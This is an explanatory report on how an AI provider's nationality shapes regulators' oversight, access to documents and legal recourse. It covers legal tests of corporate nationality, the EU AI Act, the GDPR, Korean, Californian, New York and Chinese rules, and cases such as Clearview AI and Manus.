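# Does an AI provider's nationality change oversight, audit access and legal recourse?

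## What gives an AI provider a nationality?

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, directly or through a cloud service. The strongest models come from a small number of companies in the United States, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Europe has a smaller group, led by the French company Mistral. A ministry or bank that chooses one of these models is therefore usually also choosing which country its provider comes from.

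The buyer's worries are mostly practical. If the model leaks customer records, the buyer wants to know which authority can compel an explanation. The buyer also wants to know whether any government can read the data or switch off the service, and whether a court can order payment for losses and reach a bank account to collect it. Governments increasingly answer these questions by looking at the provider's nationality, on the assumption that a domestic company is easier to inspect, question and sue.

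In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026), a policy analyst who used to work for Google and Microsoft, counted roughly 40 government-backed projects to build national models or computing capacity in late 2024. By January 2026 there were nearly 130, in more than 50 countries. Recurring motives included fear of foreign legal demands, fear of losing the service, and a wish for oversight under national law.

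Buying domestic AI is harder than it sounds. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), computer scientist James Landay says that few of the smaller firms selling "sovereign" AI are fully domestic. Most depend on Nvidia chips, American cloud partnerships or foreign models. Even if a buyer ignores the supply chain, lawyers have several ways of deciding the company's nationality.

### The legal tests

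*Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) describes three tests that courts have long used to decide a company's nationality. The simplest is incorporation, under which a company belongs to the country under whose law its founders registered it. American and British company law mostly rely on this test. It gives a certain answer with almost no effort, but it is also the easiest to manipulate, since founders can register a company more or less where they like.

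The headquarters test, which lawyers call the real seat doctrine, ties a company to the place from which its senior managers run it. Many continental European countries have traditionally preferred this test. American federal courts use it alongside the place of incorporation, and in 2010 the Supreme Court described the relevant place as the company's "nerve center". Moving a headquarters costs more than moving a registration, but many companies have done it.

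Under the control test, a company takes the nationality of whoever holds the controlling votes. Courts and legislatures tend to use this test in wars and trade disputes. In 1916 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether a tyre company counted as an enemy. The company was incorporated in England, but its directors and nearly all its shareholders were German. The Lords decided that, under a law against trading with the enemy, the answer depended on who controlled the company. In a peacetime case in 1953, an English court similarly refused to treat a film company as British because Americans owned 90% of it and it had no significant staff or assets of its own.

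The control test does not always decide a company's nationality, even when the stakes are political. In 1970 the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim compensation on behalf of a company that Belgians controlled, because the company was incorporated in Canada. Milhaupt and colleagues conclude that legal systems use different tests for different purposes, which seems right. Whether an AI provider counts as American therefore depends on the purpose of the classification. Some governments now write their own definitions of "American AI" or of an EU-controlled supplier into their purchasing rules.

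Control has also become harder to pin down. TikTok's parent company is a Cayman Islands company, global institutional investors own about 60% of its shares, and its Chinese founder, a private citizen, holds voting control. When the US Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law that forced a sale or a ban, it focused on the risk that Chinese authorities could access American users' data or influence what they saw. Milhaupt and colleagues see two new tests emerging from cases like this. The "data seat" test treats the location of data, and access to it, as a mark of nationality. The other test considers how much leverage a government has over the company, whoever owns the shares. They describe both tests as nascent, and no court has adopted either as a general rule. But both are closer to AI buyers' concerns than the place of incorporation is.

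### Servers, subsidiaries, clouds and staff

The location of a provider's servers is probably the fact most commonly mistaken for its nationality. Under international law, a state may claim authority over what happens on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act (the nationality principle). If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, Norway can claim authority over what happens there and the United States can claim authority over the company.

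Foreign companies often operate local data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number, but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, which is probably an undercount. These figures are rough because the data stop in late 2024, announced investment stands in for computing capacity, and the operator is unknown for projects worth 36% of the total. Even so, only a very large error would overturn the finding that foreign operators are common.

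In Computer Weekly's *Why legal control beats location in data sovereignty*, Jake Madders, whose British hosting company sells an alternative to American providers, argues that location provides "almost no real protection". His argument rests on the CLOUD Act, an American law that requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Madders is right that a London data centre does not put an American company beyond American law. But location still matters a good deal for access by British authorities, because British police can enter a building in London but not one in Virginia.

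The company that hosts a model may not be its provider. A customer that uses a French model on Microsoft's cloud has a French provider and an American host, each answerable to its own government. If a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, a customer can use it without a provider. A German firm that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines uses a Chinese model, but no Chinese company sees its data or can cut off its access.

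A foreign provider may also have a local subsidiary that signs the contract or a local office where its staff work. Either can amount to what lawyers call an establishment, a lasting local presence through which the authorities can reach a foreign company, but neither changes the nationality of the company behind it. In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by the American law firm Jones Day about a search of its German office. The court held that Jones Day could not claim the constitutional protection of a domestic entity, despite its German office, because it was organised under Ohio law and had its real seat in the United States.

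### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide a state's power over a company into three parts. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that cover the company. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of courts and tribunals to decide a case against it. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make it comply, for instance by seizing money or entering premises. A state can make rules and hear cases about conduct abroad, but its power to enforce mostly stops at its border, because its officers may not act on another state's territory without that state's consent.

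Clearview AI, an American company, scraped images of people, including UK residents, from the web and social media to build a facial recognition database. According to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview won its first appeal, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that result and held that the regulator does have jurisdiction. The reason, according to the law firm summary RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, is that Clearview's scraping and indexing counts as monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and how large any fine should be. In December 2025,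 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to take the jurisdiction point to the Court of Appeal.

Britain has a rule that covers Clearview, if the ruling stands, and tribunals that will hear the case. But if Clearview loses and refuses to pay, British bailiffs cannot collect from an American bank account, and British officials cannot delete files from an American server. The regulator would need help from an American court, or Clearview assets in Britain worth seizing. Richardson and colleagues make the same point about data centres. Claiming jurisdiction does not give a government control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

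The public bodies that deal most with AI providers hold very different shares of these powers:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, sits within the US Commerce Department.
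- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports national authorities and handles reports of security incidents and vulnerabilities.

Of these, only the AI Office belongs to an institution that can fine a company over its models.

### Three hard cases

OpenAI is a Delaware company run from San Francisco, but its European customers sign their contracts with OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary in Dublin. Mistral is a French company run from Paris, but it has an office in California, and its shareholders include American venture funds and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which bought about 11% of the company in 2025. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, has changed nationality twice in a year under at least one test.

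| Company | Incorporation | Headquarters | Ownership and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for a European customer | Irish (the subsidiary that signs); American (the parent) | American | American |
| Mistral | French | French | French founders, with Dutch and American shareholders; the answer turns on voting rights |
| Manus in January 2026, under Meta | Singaporean | Singaporean | American |
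| Manus in October 2026, after Meta's exit | Singaporean, with a Chinese joint venture reportedly under consideration | Singaporean | Mainly Chinese investors; Tencent reportedly the largest, with a minority stake |

The first two cases are easier than they look. OpenAI is Irish only on the weakest test, and only through its subsidiary. A court that reasoned like the English one in the 1953 film case would ask what staff and assets the Dublin company has of its own. Mistral is French by incorporation and headquarters. Its Californian office gives American authorities a local presence to act against, as Jones Day's office did for German authorities, but doesn't make Mistral American on any test. Control is uncertain because shareholders can settle who decides what in private agreements.

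Manus is not strictly a provider, because it builds no model of its own and runs its agent on Western ones (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*), but its nationality has had an unusually public test. Chinese engineers started it in 2022 under the name Butterfly Effect. According to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, it raised $75 million from the American venture firm Benchmark in April 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore. By July it had shut its Chinese offices, and its parent had become a Singapore company. Crellin writes that the move got it around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. Critics call such moves "Singapore washing".

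Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, and promised "no continuing Chinese ownership". According to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), the deal closed in late December, and the first official Chinese comment came on 8 January, when the commerce ministry said it would look into the deal. In March, Chinese officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* that, according to the state broadcaster, the order targeted companies that go abroad "bath-style", by washing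 off their Chinese origins.

Chinese regulators ordered Meta's purchase of Manus undone four months after it had closed, although Meta insisted that it had complied with the law. On the day of the order, Manus was incorporated and headquartered in Singapore and under American control, so none of the classical tests of nationality made it Chinese.

In August Manus announced that it was independent again, and in October it raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round together and that the Chinese technology company Tencent also invested. It is less clear where Manus will have its legal home. In June The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that Manus might become a joint venture under Chinese law. In July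 TMTPost's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* reported that it would keep its main entity in Singapore. A Hong Kong listing, which AsiaOne says will not start before 2027, may settle the question. Milhaupt and colleagues cite reports that Chinese regulators now want domestic companies that list there to be Hong Kong or mainland companies. Journalists also describe Manus's nationality differently. In April the Chinese outlet Caixin called it "Singapore-based", and in October Deutscher, writing for an American outlet, called it a Chinese startup.

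### Why nationality might matter

People who choose or exclude providers by nationality usually rely on one of three claims, often without saying which.

The most literal claim is that nationality matters in itself, because rules give domestic and foreign companies different rights and duties. Jones Day lost its constitutional complaint for this reason. If the claim holds for AI, two providers with the same staff numbers, assets and sales in a country should face different powers there if only one of them is foreign.

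One could also argue that nationality is only a proxy for where a provider has its staff, assets and revenue. On this view, the British regulator has had trouble with Clearview because whatever Britain would need to seize or search is probably elsewhere, and Clearview being American has little to do with it. OpenAI, with a Dublin subsidiary and many paying customers in Europe, should then be about as easy for European authorities to reach as Mistral is. A European company that kept its money and engineers in California would be harder to reach than either. If this is right, a buyer who cares about oversight should look at which staff, assets and revenue the authorities can reach and mostly ignore the provider's nationality.

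Finally, there is the claim that nationality matters mainly because the home government can make the company do things, or stop it from doing them, whatever anyone else wants. Local presence does not prevent this. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls, argues that access to foreign-controlled AI can vanish within days, whether or not the customer's country is an ally. Its example is the American government's suspension that year of foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American customers.

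Manus looks like good evidence that a home government keeps a grip on its companies. But the Chinese authorities' hold on the company ran through its founders, who were in Beijing, and perhaps through Meta, which sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies and had its own reasons to avoid a fight. Neither hold depended on Manus being a Chinese company, so the episode could also support the claim that nationality is a proxy for having assets within a government's reach, in this case two people in Beijing. Separating the two readings would require a case in which a home government gets its way with a company that has no people, property or sales left in the country.

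## Which rules treat foreign providers differently from domestic ones?

Most statutes that regulators apply to AI providers don't mention nationality. They cover anyone who sells into a territory or trains a large enough model, and some add a duty for companies with no local presence. A foreign company can often avoid this duty by opening an office.

### The EU AI Act

As amended in July 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The amendments were mainly later deadlines for high-risk uses, some new prohibitions and simplifications, according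 to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

Article 53 sets out the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

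Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties don't depend on where the provider comes from, so Mistral, OpenAI and Alibaba have the same duties for comparable models.

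Providers established outside the EU have one extra duty. Under Article 54, they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. Authorities can contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The duty is the same for providers from allied and rival countries, so it applies equally to a company in London and one in Hangzhou.

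Article 54's requirement to appoint an authorised representative in the EU is a small burden for a large American company. Nothing in the article prevents a provider from appointing its own European subsidiary, so OpenAI could appoint its Dublin company. A provider with no European staff would have to find someone willing to take the mandate.

The copy of a foreign provider's paperwork that its representative must keep for ten years is probably the most useful part for regulators, because they can reach it. But the representative can only hand over what the provider has supplied. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warns the AI Office but leaves it without a local contact when it most needs one.

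A provider of an open-source model needs no representative if it releases the model under a free licence that allows use, modification and distribution, and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and usage. It also doesn't have to keep the technical documentation or write the information for companies that build on the model, but the copyright policy and training summary are still required. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

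A Chinese company that publishes the weights of a mid-sized model on these terms therefore owes European authorities very little, and they have nobody in Europe to contact about it. A French company that does the same has the same obligations, but the authorities can contact its office. This gap is smaller than it sounds because anyone can download an open model and test it, although they cannot learn from the weights how the company trained it.

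### Who signed the code of practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission by other means that they meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently.

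The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 its list had 21, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list does not give the companies' countries. The table sorts the signatories by where each company started.

| Country | Signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer; xAI for one chapter |
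| France | Linagora, Mistral AI, Pleias |
| Italy | Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs |
| Netherlands | Dweve |
| Canada | Cohere |
| Israel | Bria AI |
| Unclear | AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| China | None |

Even here the tests of nationality disagree, since Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company that belongs to Switzerland's Swisscom.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are among the companies that did not sign the code. Meta refused publicly in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Other American companies signed, but no Chinese company did. Chinese providers may have had several reasons for not signing. They often release open weights, which may exempt them from part of the Act, and they have fewer European business customers to reassure. They may also not want a closer relationship with the Commission.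 The list of signatories does not show which explanation is right. Providers that did not sign still have obligations under the Act.

### Data protection and the one-stop shop

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to AI providers because prompts, chat logs and training data usually contain personal data. It covers personal data that a company processes in the context of its EU establishment's activities, wherever the servers are. Article 3(2) extends the law to companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Britain kept the same rule after leaving the EU, and its Upper Tribunal relied on the monitoring provision when it ruled against Clearview.

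A company that falls under the GDPR only through Article 3(2) must appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27, with an exception for occasional, low-risk processing. The representative receives letters from regulators and individuals, and is much like the AI Act's authorised representative. Under the GDPR, a stable local office or subsidiary normally counts as an establishment of the foreign company, but under the AI Act the test is where the provider itself is established. OpenAI probably counts as established in the EU under the GDPR, through its Dublin subsidiary, and as a third-country provider under the AI Act, if the American parent is the provider.

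The GDPR makes a bigger difference in how many regulators a company faces. Each EU country has its own data protection authority, and a company that operates across the EU could in principle face all of them. The one-stop shop prevents this for companies with a main establishment in the EU. The authority in the country where that establishment is located becomes the lead authority and investigates on behalf of the others. It then sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding decision. Another authority can act alone in an emergency, but its measures apply only in its own country and for at most three months.

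A company with no EU establishment can't deal with a single lead authority under the GDPR, even if it appoints an Article 27 representative. Every national authority can investigate and fine it separately, as several did with Clearview and others started to do with DeepSeek in early 2025.

Oversight of OpenAI under European data protection rules changed after it opened a headquarters in Dublin, though it remained an American company. In March 2023, when it had no European establishment, Italy's data protection authority ordered it on its own initiative to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about a month. In early 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data. When the Italian authority finished its investigation in December 2024, it passed the file to its Irish counterpart, which had become the lead authority.

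The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that a company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If the company makes those decisions in San Francisco or Beijing, the GDPR's one-stop shop doesn't apply. This gives regulators some protection against companies that open a nominal office in the country they expect to be most lenient. It also means that the status of a foreign company's European headquarters depends on internal decision-making, which outsiders will find hard to check.

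It isn't obvious that regulators should prefer a provider with a local establishment. The Irish authority is better placed than any other to get answers from OpenAI, because the company has staff and a legal entity in Ireland. But the Italian authority can open a case against DeepSeek and decide it alone, whereas its complaints about OpenAI mostly have to go through the Irish authority, and its complaints about Mistral through the French one. For an Italian regulator, a French provider and an American provider with an Irish headquarters are in much the same position.

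Under the AI Act, foreign and European providers of general-purpose models have the same supervisor. The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, through the AI Office.

### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Foreign AI businesses that are large enough and have no office in Korea must also appoint a local agent.

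The US government's International Trade Administration gives three thresholds, and meeting any one of them is sufficient:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

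A smaller company may also need an agent if the science ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a violation.

The foreign company's agent reports on safety measures for systems above a computing threshold and handles applications to confirm whether a system is "high-impact". The law treats any violation by the agent as the company's own, according to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers. This prevents a provider from blaming its agent, but doesn't make the provider much easier to punish. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* described plans for a guidance period before the ministry starts imposing fines.

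Critics object to the rule for opposite reasons. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calls the thresholds arbitrary and argues that Korea should remove them and base oversight on whether a system is high-impact, whoever makes it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary on the website of a privacy professionals' association, complains that the thresholds are so high that they shield all but the largest technology companies.

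The second complaint seems too strong. A company needs to meet only one threshold, and $6.6 million of AI revenue is not much for an AI company, though it matters a lot whether sales outside Korea count. ITIF has a point that size is a poor stand-in for risk. But the agent mostly substitutes for the address a Korean company already has, so the duty doesn't seem seriously discriminatory. A foreign provider can also avoid the duty by opening an office in Korea. OpenAI, which set up in Seoul in 2025, probably doesn't need an agent.

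### California and New York

The two most important American state laws, California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)) and New York's RAISE Act, apply to "frontier developers" regardless of where they are established. These are people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

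The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Both laws count affiliates' revenue, so if Alibaba trained a model above the computing threshold, its AI division would have these duties even if its own sales were below $500 million.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law but kept several provisions of their own.

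The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's definitions contain no such limit, although American courts generally presume that a state's laws don't govern conduct entirely outside that state.

Under the wording of New York's act, a Chinese model operates in the state if a Manhattan bank downloads it and runs it on its own machines, even if the developer has never had a customer there. The act also lacks the EU's exception for open-source models. A Chinese developer that met both thresholds would therefore have duties in New York because of how others used its model. It is unclear whether New York would try to enforce them.

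New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what they must file, including the address of their principal place of business, every office in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years, while a listed company need only name owners of at least 50%. Registration is open, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

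The filing would give New York most of the information it needs to work out a company's nationality under the headquarters and control tests, but the law doesn't treat companies differently based on nationality. It doesn't require a local agent, and the three contacts can be anywhere.

Some smaller provisions favour Americans. Both states allow developers to redact published documents to protect the national security of the United States or to comply with federal or state law, but neither makes the same allowance for foreign law. If Chinese secrecy rules barred a Chinese developer from publishing part of its safety framework, the developer would have to break one country's law or the other's, unless it could justify the redaction on another ground such as trade secrets. New York also exempts academic research, but only at universities in the state. This exemption has little effect at present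 because universities rarely train models with anywhere near 10²⁶ operations.

### China and Britain

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide services to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that develop or use it without offering it to the public. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Chinese companies must do this too, and hundreds of services have done so.

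On paper, the Measures apply based on a provider's presence in the market, as the EU's rules do. But they also require foreign-funded services to comply with China's rules on foreign investment, which limit foreign ownership in parts of the internet and telecoms industry. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can tell other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

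Foreign models have struggled to enter the Chinese market. Apple built ChatGPT into its phone software elsewhere, but Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's models for iPhones sold in China. This doesn't prove that regulators turn foreign models away, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in mainland China and Apple needed another partner anyway. Still, Apple chose a Chinese provider even though it had perhaps the strongest reason of any American company to get a foreign model approved there.

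Britain has no general AI statute. A foreign provider there is covered by existing laws, including the UK GDPR with its duty to appoint a representative, and by any voluntary commitments it has made. In December 2026 developers including the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Voluntary pledges don't depend on jurisdiction, so they are an easy way to get a commitment from a foreign company, but a regulator can't fine anyone for breaking one.

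### How many laws use nationality?

| Law | What triggers it | What changes for a foreign provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Must appoint an authorised representative if established outside the EU; most open-source models are exempt |
| GDPR | An EU establishment, or offering services to people in the EU or monitoring them | With no EU establishment, must usually appoint a representative and faces every national authority separately |
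| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on users or markets in Korea | With no Korean office, must appoint an agent above certain revenue or user thresholds |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | No extra duty, but no right to redact documents to comply with foreign law |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as in California |
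| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Foreign-investment limits apply; the authorities can block services from abroad |
| Britain | No general AI statute | Under data protection law, must usually appoint a representative if it has no British establishment |

None of the six statutes uses nationality to decide whom it covers. Four base coverage on a connection to the market or to people in the territory, and the GDPR also counts an establishment there. The two American statutes base it on computing power. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Korean law add a duty that depends on where a provider is established. Only China's rules consider ownership, which determines nationality under the control test, and they do so by reference to another body of law.

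For a European buyer, choosing Mistral over OpenAI changes very little about which rules apply. Both companies have the same duties under the AI Act, except that OpenAI must appoint an EU representative, which can be its own Dublin office. Each also has a single lead authority for data protection. DeepSeek's position differs because it has no European headquarters. If it opened one that made its own decisions about European users' data, it would still be a Chinese company, but most of the difference in the rules would disappear.

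## Can a regulator force a foreign provider to hand over documents?

Most laws that cover AI providers treat foreign and domestic companies alike. A regulator can request documents from a provider anywhere in the world, and providers that want to do business in the regulator's country usually reply. But if a provider refuses, the regulator can only force it to comply by acting on something within reach, such as an office, a bank account or the provider's access to customers. Two of the best-documented refusals came from Clearview AI, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and European regulators have got less out of Clearview.

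### How a request works

Under the GDPR, a national data protection authority can order a company or its EU representative to provide any information the authority needs for its work. The authority lists its questions and, because the GDPR doesn't set a deadline, chooses one itself, often a few weeks.

The AI Act has a similar procedure for general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a provider for the technical documentation the provider has to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer or authorised representative may reply, but the provider remains responsible. The Commission has been able to fine providers under these rules since August 2026, and has reportedly put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

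A company that receives a request can answer it, ask for more time, or argue that the law doesn't apply to it. Staying silent rarely prevents a decision against it. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so a regulator that receives no evidence can find a breach from what it can see, such as the privacy policy and the app. The regulator can also fine the company for not answering.

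| Who asks | Maximum fine for not answering | Penalty for false answers |
|---|---|---|
| An EU data protection authority, under the GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No separate penalty |
| The European Commission, about a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| Britain's Information Commissioner | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A criminal offence, if deliberate or reckless |
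| Italy's competition authority, in a consumer case | €20,000 | €40,000 |

These maximums are the same for domestic and foreign companies. But a company that still refuses is easier to investigate if it has a local office, which the authorities can search. In February 2026 French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of X, the social network that belongs to the same group as xAI, in a criminal investigation that covered the chatbot Grok. Prosecutors have wider powers than a data protection authority, but neither could have searched an office in California.

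If the company has no office or assets in the country, the regulator can still fine it, order it to stop processing local users' data, and warn the public. It can also ask app stores or internet providers to block the service. The fine is the weakest of these measures because the regulator will probably never collect it.

### Why courts abroad don't collect the fines

A regulator could in principle ask a court in the company's home country to collect an unpaid fine, but courts usually refuse. In 1825 John Marshall, the American chief justice, wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American and English courts still apply this rule to foreign fines and taxes. Most American states have also adopted a model law on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties.

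Courts are reluctant to collect foreign fines mainly because a fine is a government's punishment for disobeying it. If an American court collected a British fine, the British government would in effect be using its power inside the United States. Judges also don't want to decide which foreign punishments deserve their help. A court that collected privacy fines for Britain would have to explain why it would not collect a fine that Russia had imposed on a newspaper. Courts are much more willing to enforce a foreign judgment that awards damages to a private person.

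Under a 2017 EU regulation, national consumer authorities must act on each other's requests against companies in their own countries. Italy's competition authority could ask its French counterpart to act against Mistral, but it has no similar arrangement with American or Chinese authorities. This makes European providers easier for Italy to reach than non-European ones, although much of the difference disappears when an American company has an Irish subsidiary, because Italy can ask the Irish authority to act.

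A provider's home government can also directly help or hinder a request for documents. American law lets the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, gather information for foreign authorities, but the Commission chooses when to do so. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval, though it isn't clear whether a foreign privacy regulator always counts as such a body. On paper, a Chinese provider may therefore need its government's permission to answer a request that an American provider could answer without it.

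Companies can also challenge a foreign regulator's demands in their own courts. In October 2025 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the demands violated its constitutional rights. 4chan is not an AI provider, but an American AI company without British assets could take the same position.

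### Clearview AI and the fines nobody collected

Clearview sells police forces and security agencies access to a database of tens of billions of face images from the public web. A customer uploads a photograph and receives a report of similar faces with related data. More than four years after the British regulator fined it £7.5 million, the courts have still not settled whether the regulator had the power to do so.

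In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, held that UK data protection law did not cover Clearview's processing because the company did it for foreign state bodies. The Upper Tribunal agreed that the processing was related to monitoring people's behaviour, but held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that the relevant exclusion covers only activities that states have reserved for themselves.

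The Upper Tribunal reads "monitoring" broadly enough that no human has to be watching anyone. The law can also cover a company whose processing is only related to monitoring by someone else. An AI company that builds a dataset or tool for customers who track people could therefore fall under British law even if it tracks no one itself.

Clearview's appeal reached the Court of Appeal on 19 October 2026. It concerns the reach of both the EU's GDPR and the British version, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), a notice from the barristers' chambers that acted for both sides. The ruling could therefore interest courts elsewhere in Europe, but it would not bind them.

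Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour, or that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring in the sense the law requires. It also argues that the law does not cover its work for foreign state clients. This summary comes from Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, which had to rely on the account of an opponent, the campaign group Privacy International. The group intervened to support the regulator and argued that a private company cannot claim a protection that belongs to governments. The hearing was due to last three days, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

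Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This seems odd for a company with no assets in Britain to seize. Perhaps Clearview can't easily tell which faces belong to UK residents, so full compliance would mean deleting far more than British data. It may also worry about how courts and customers elsewhere would treat a final ruling against it.

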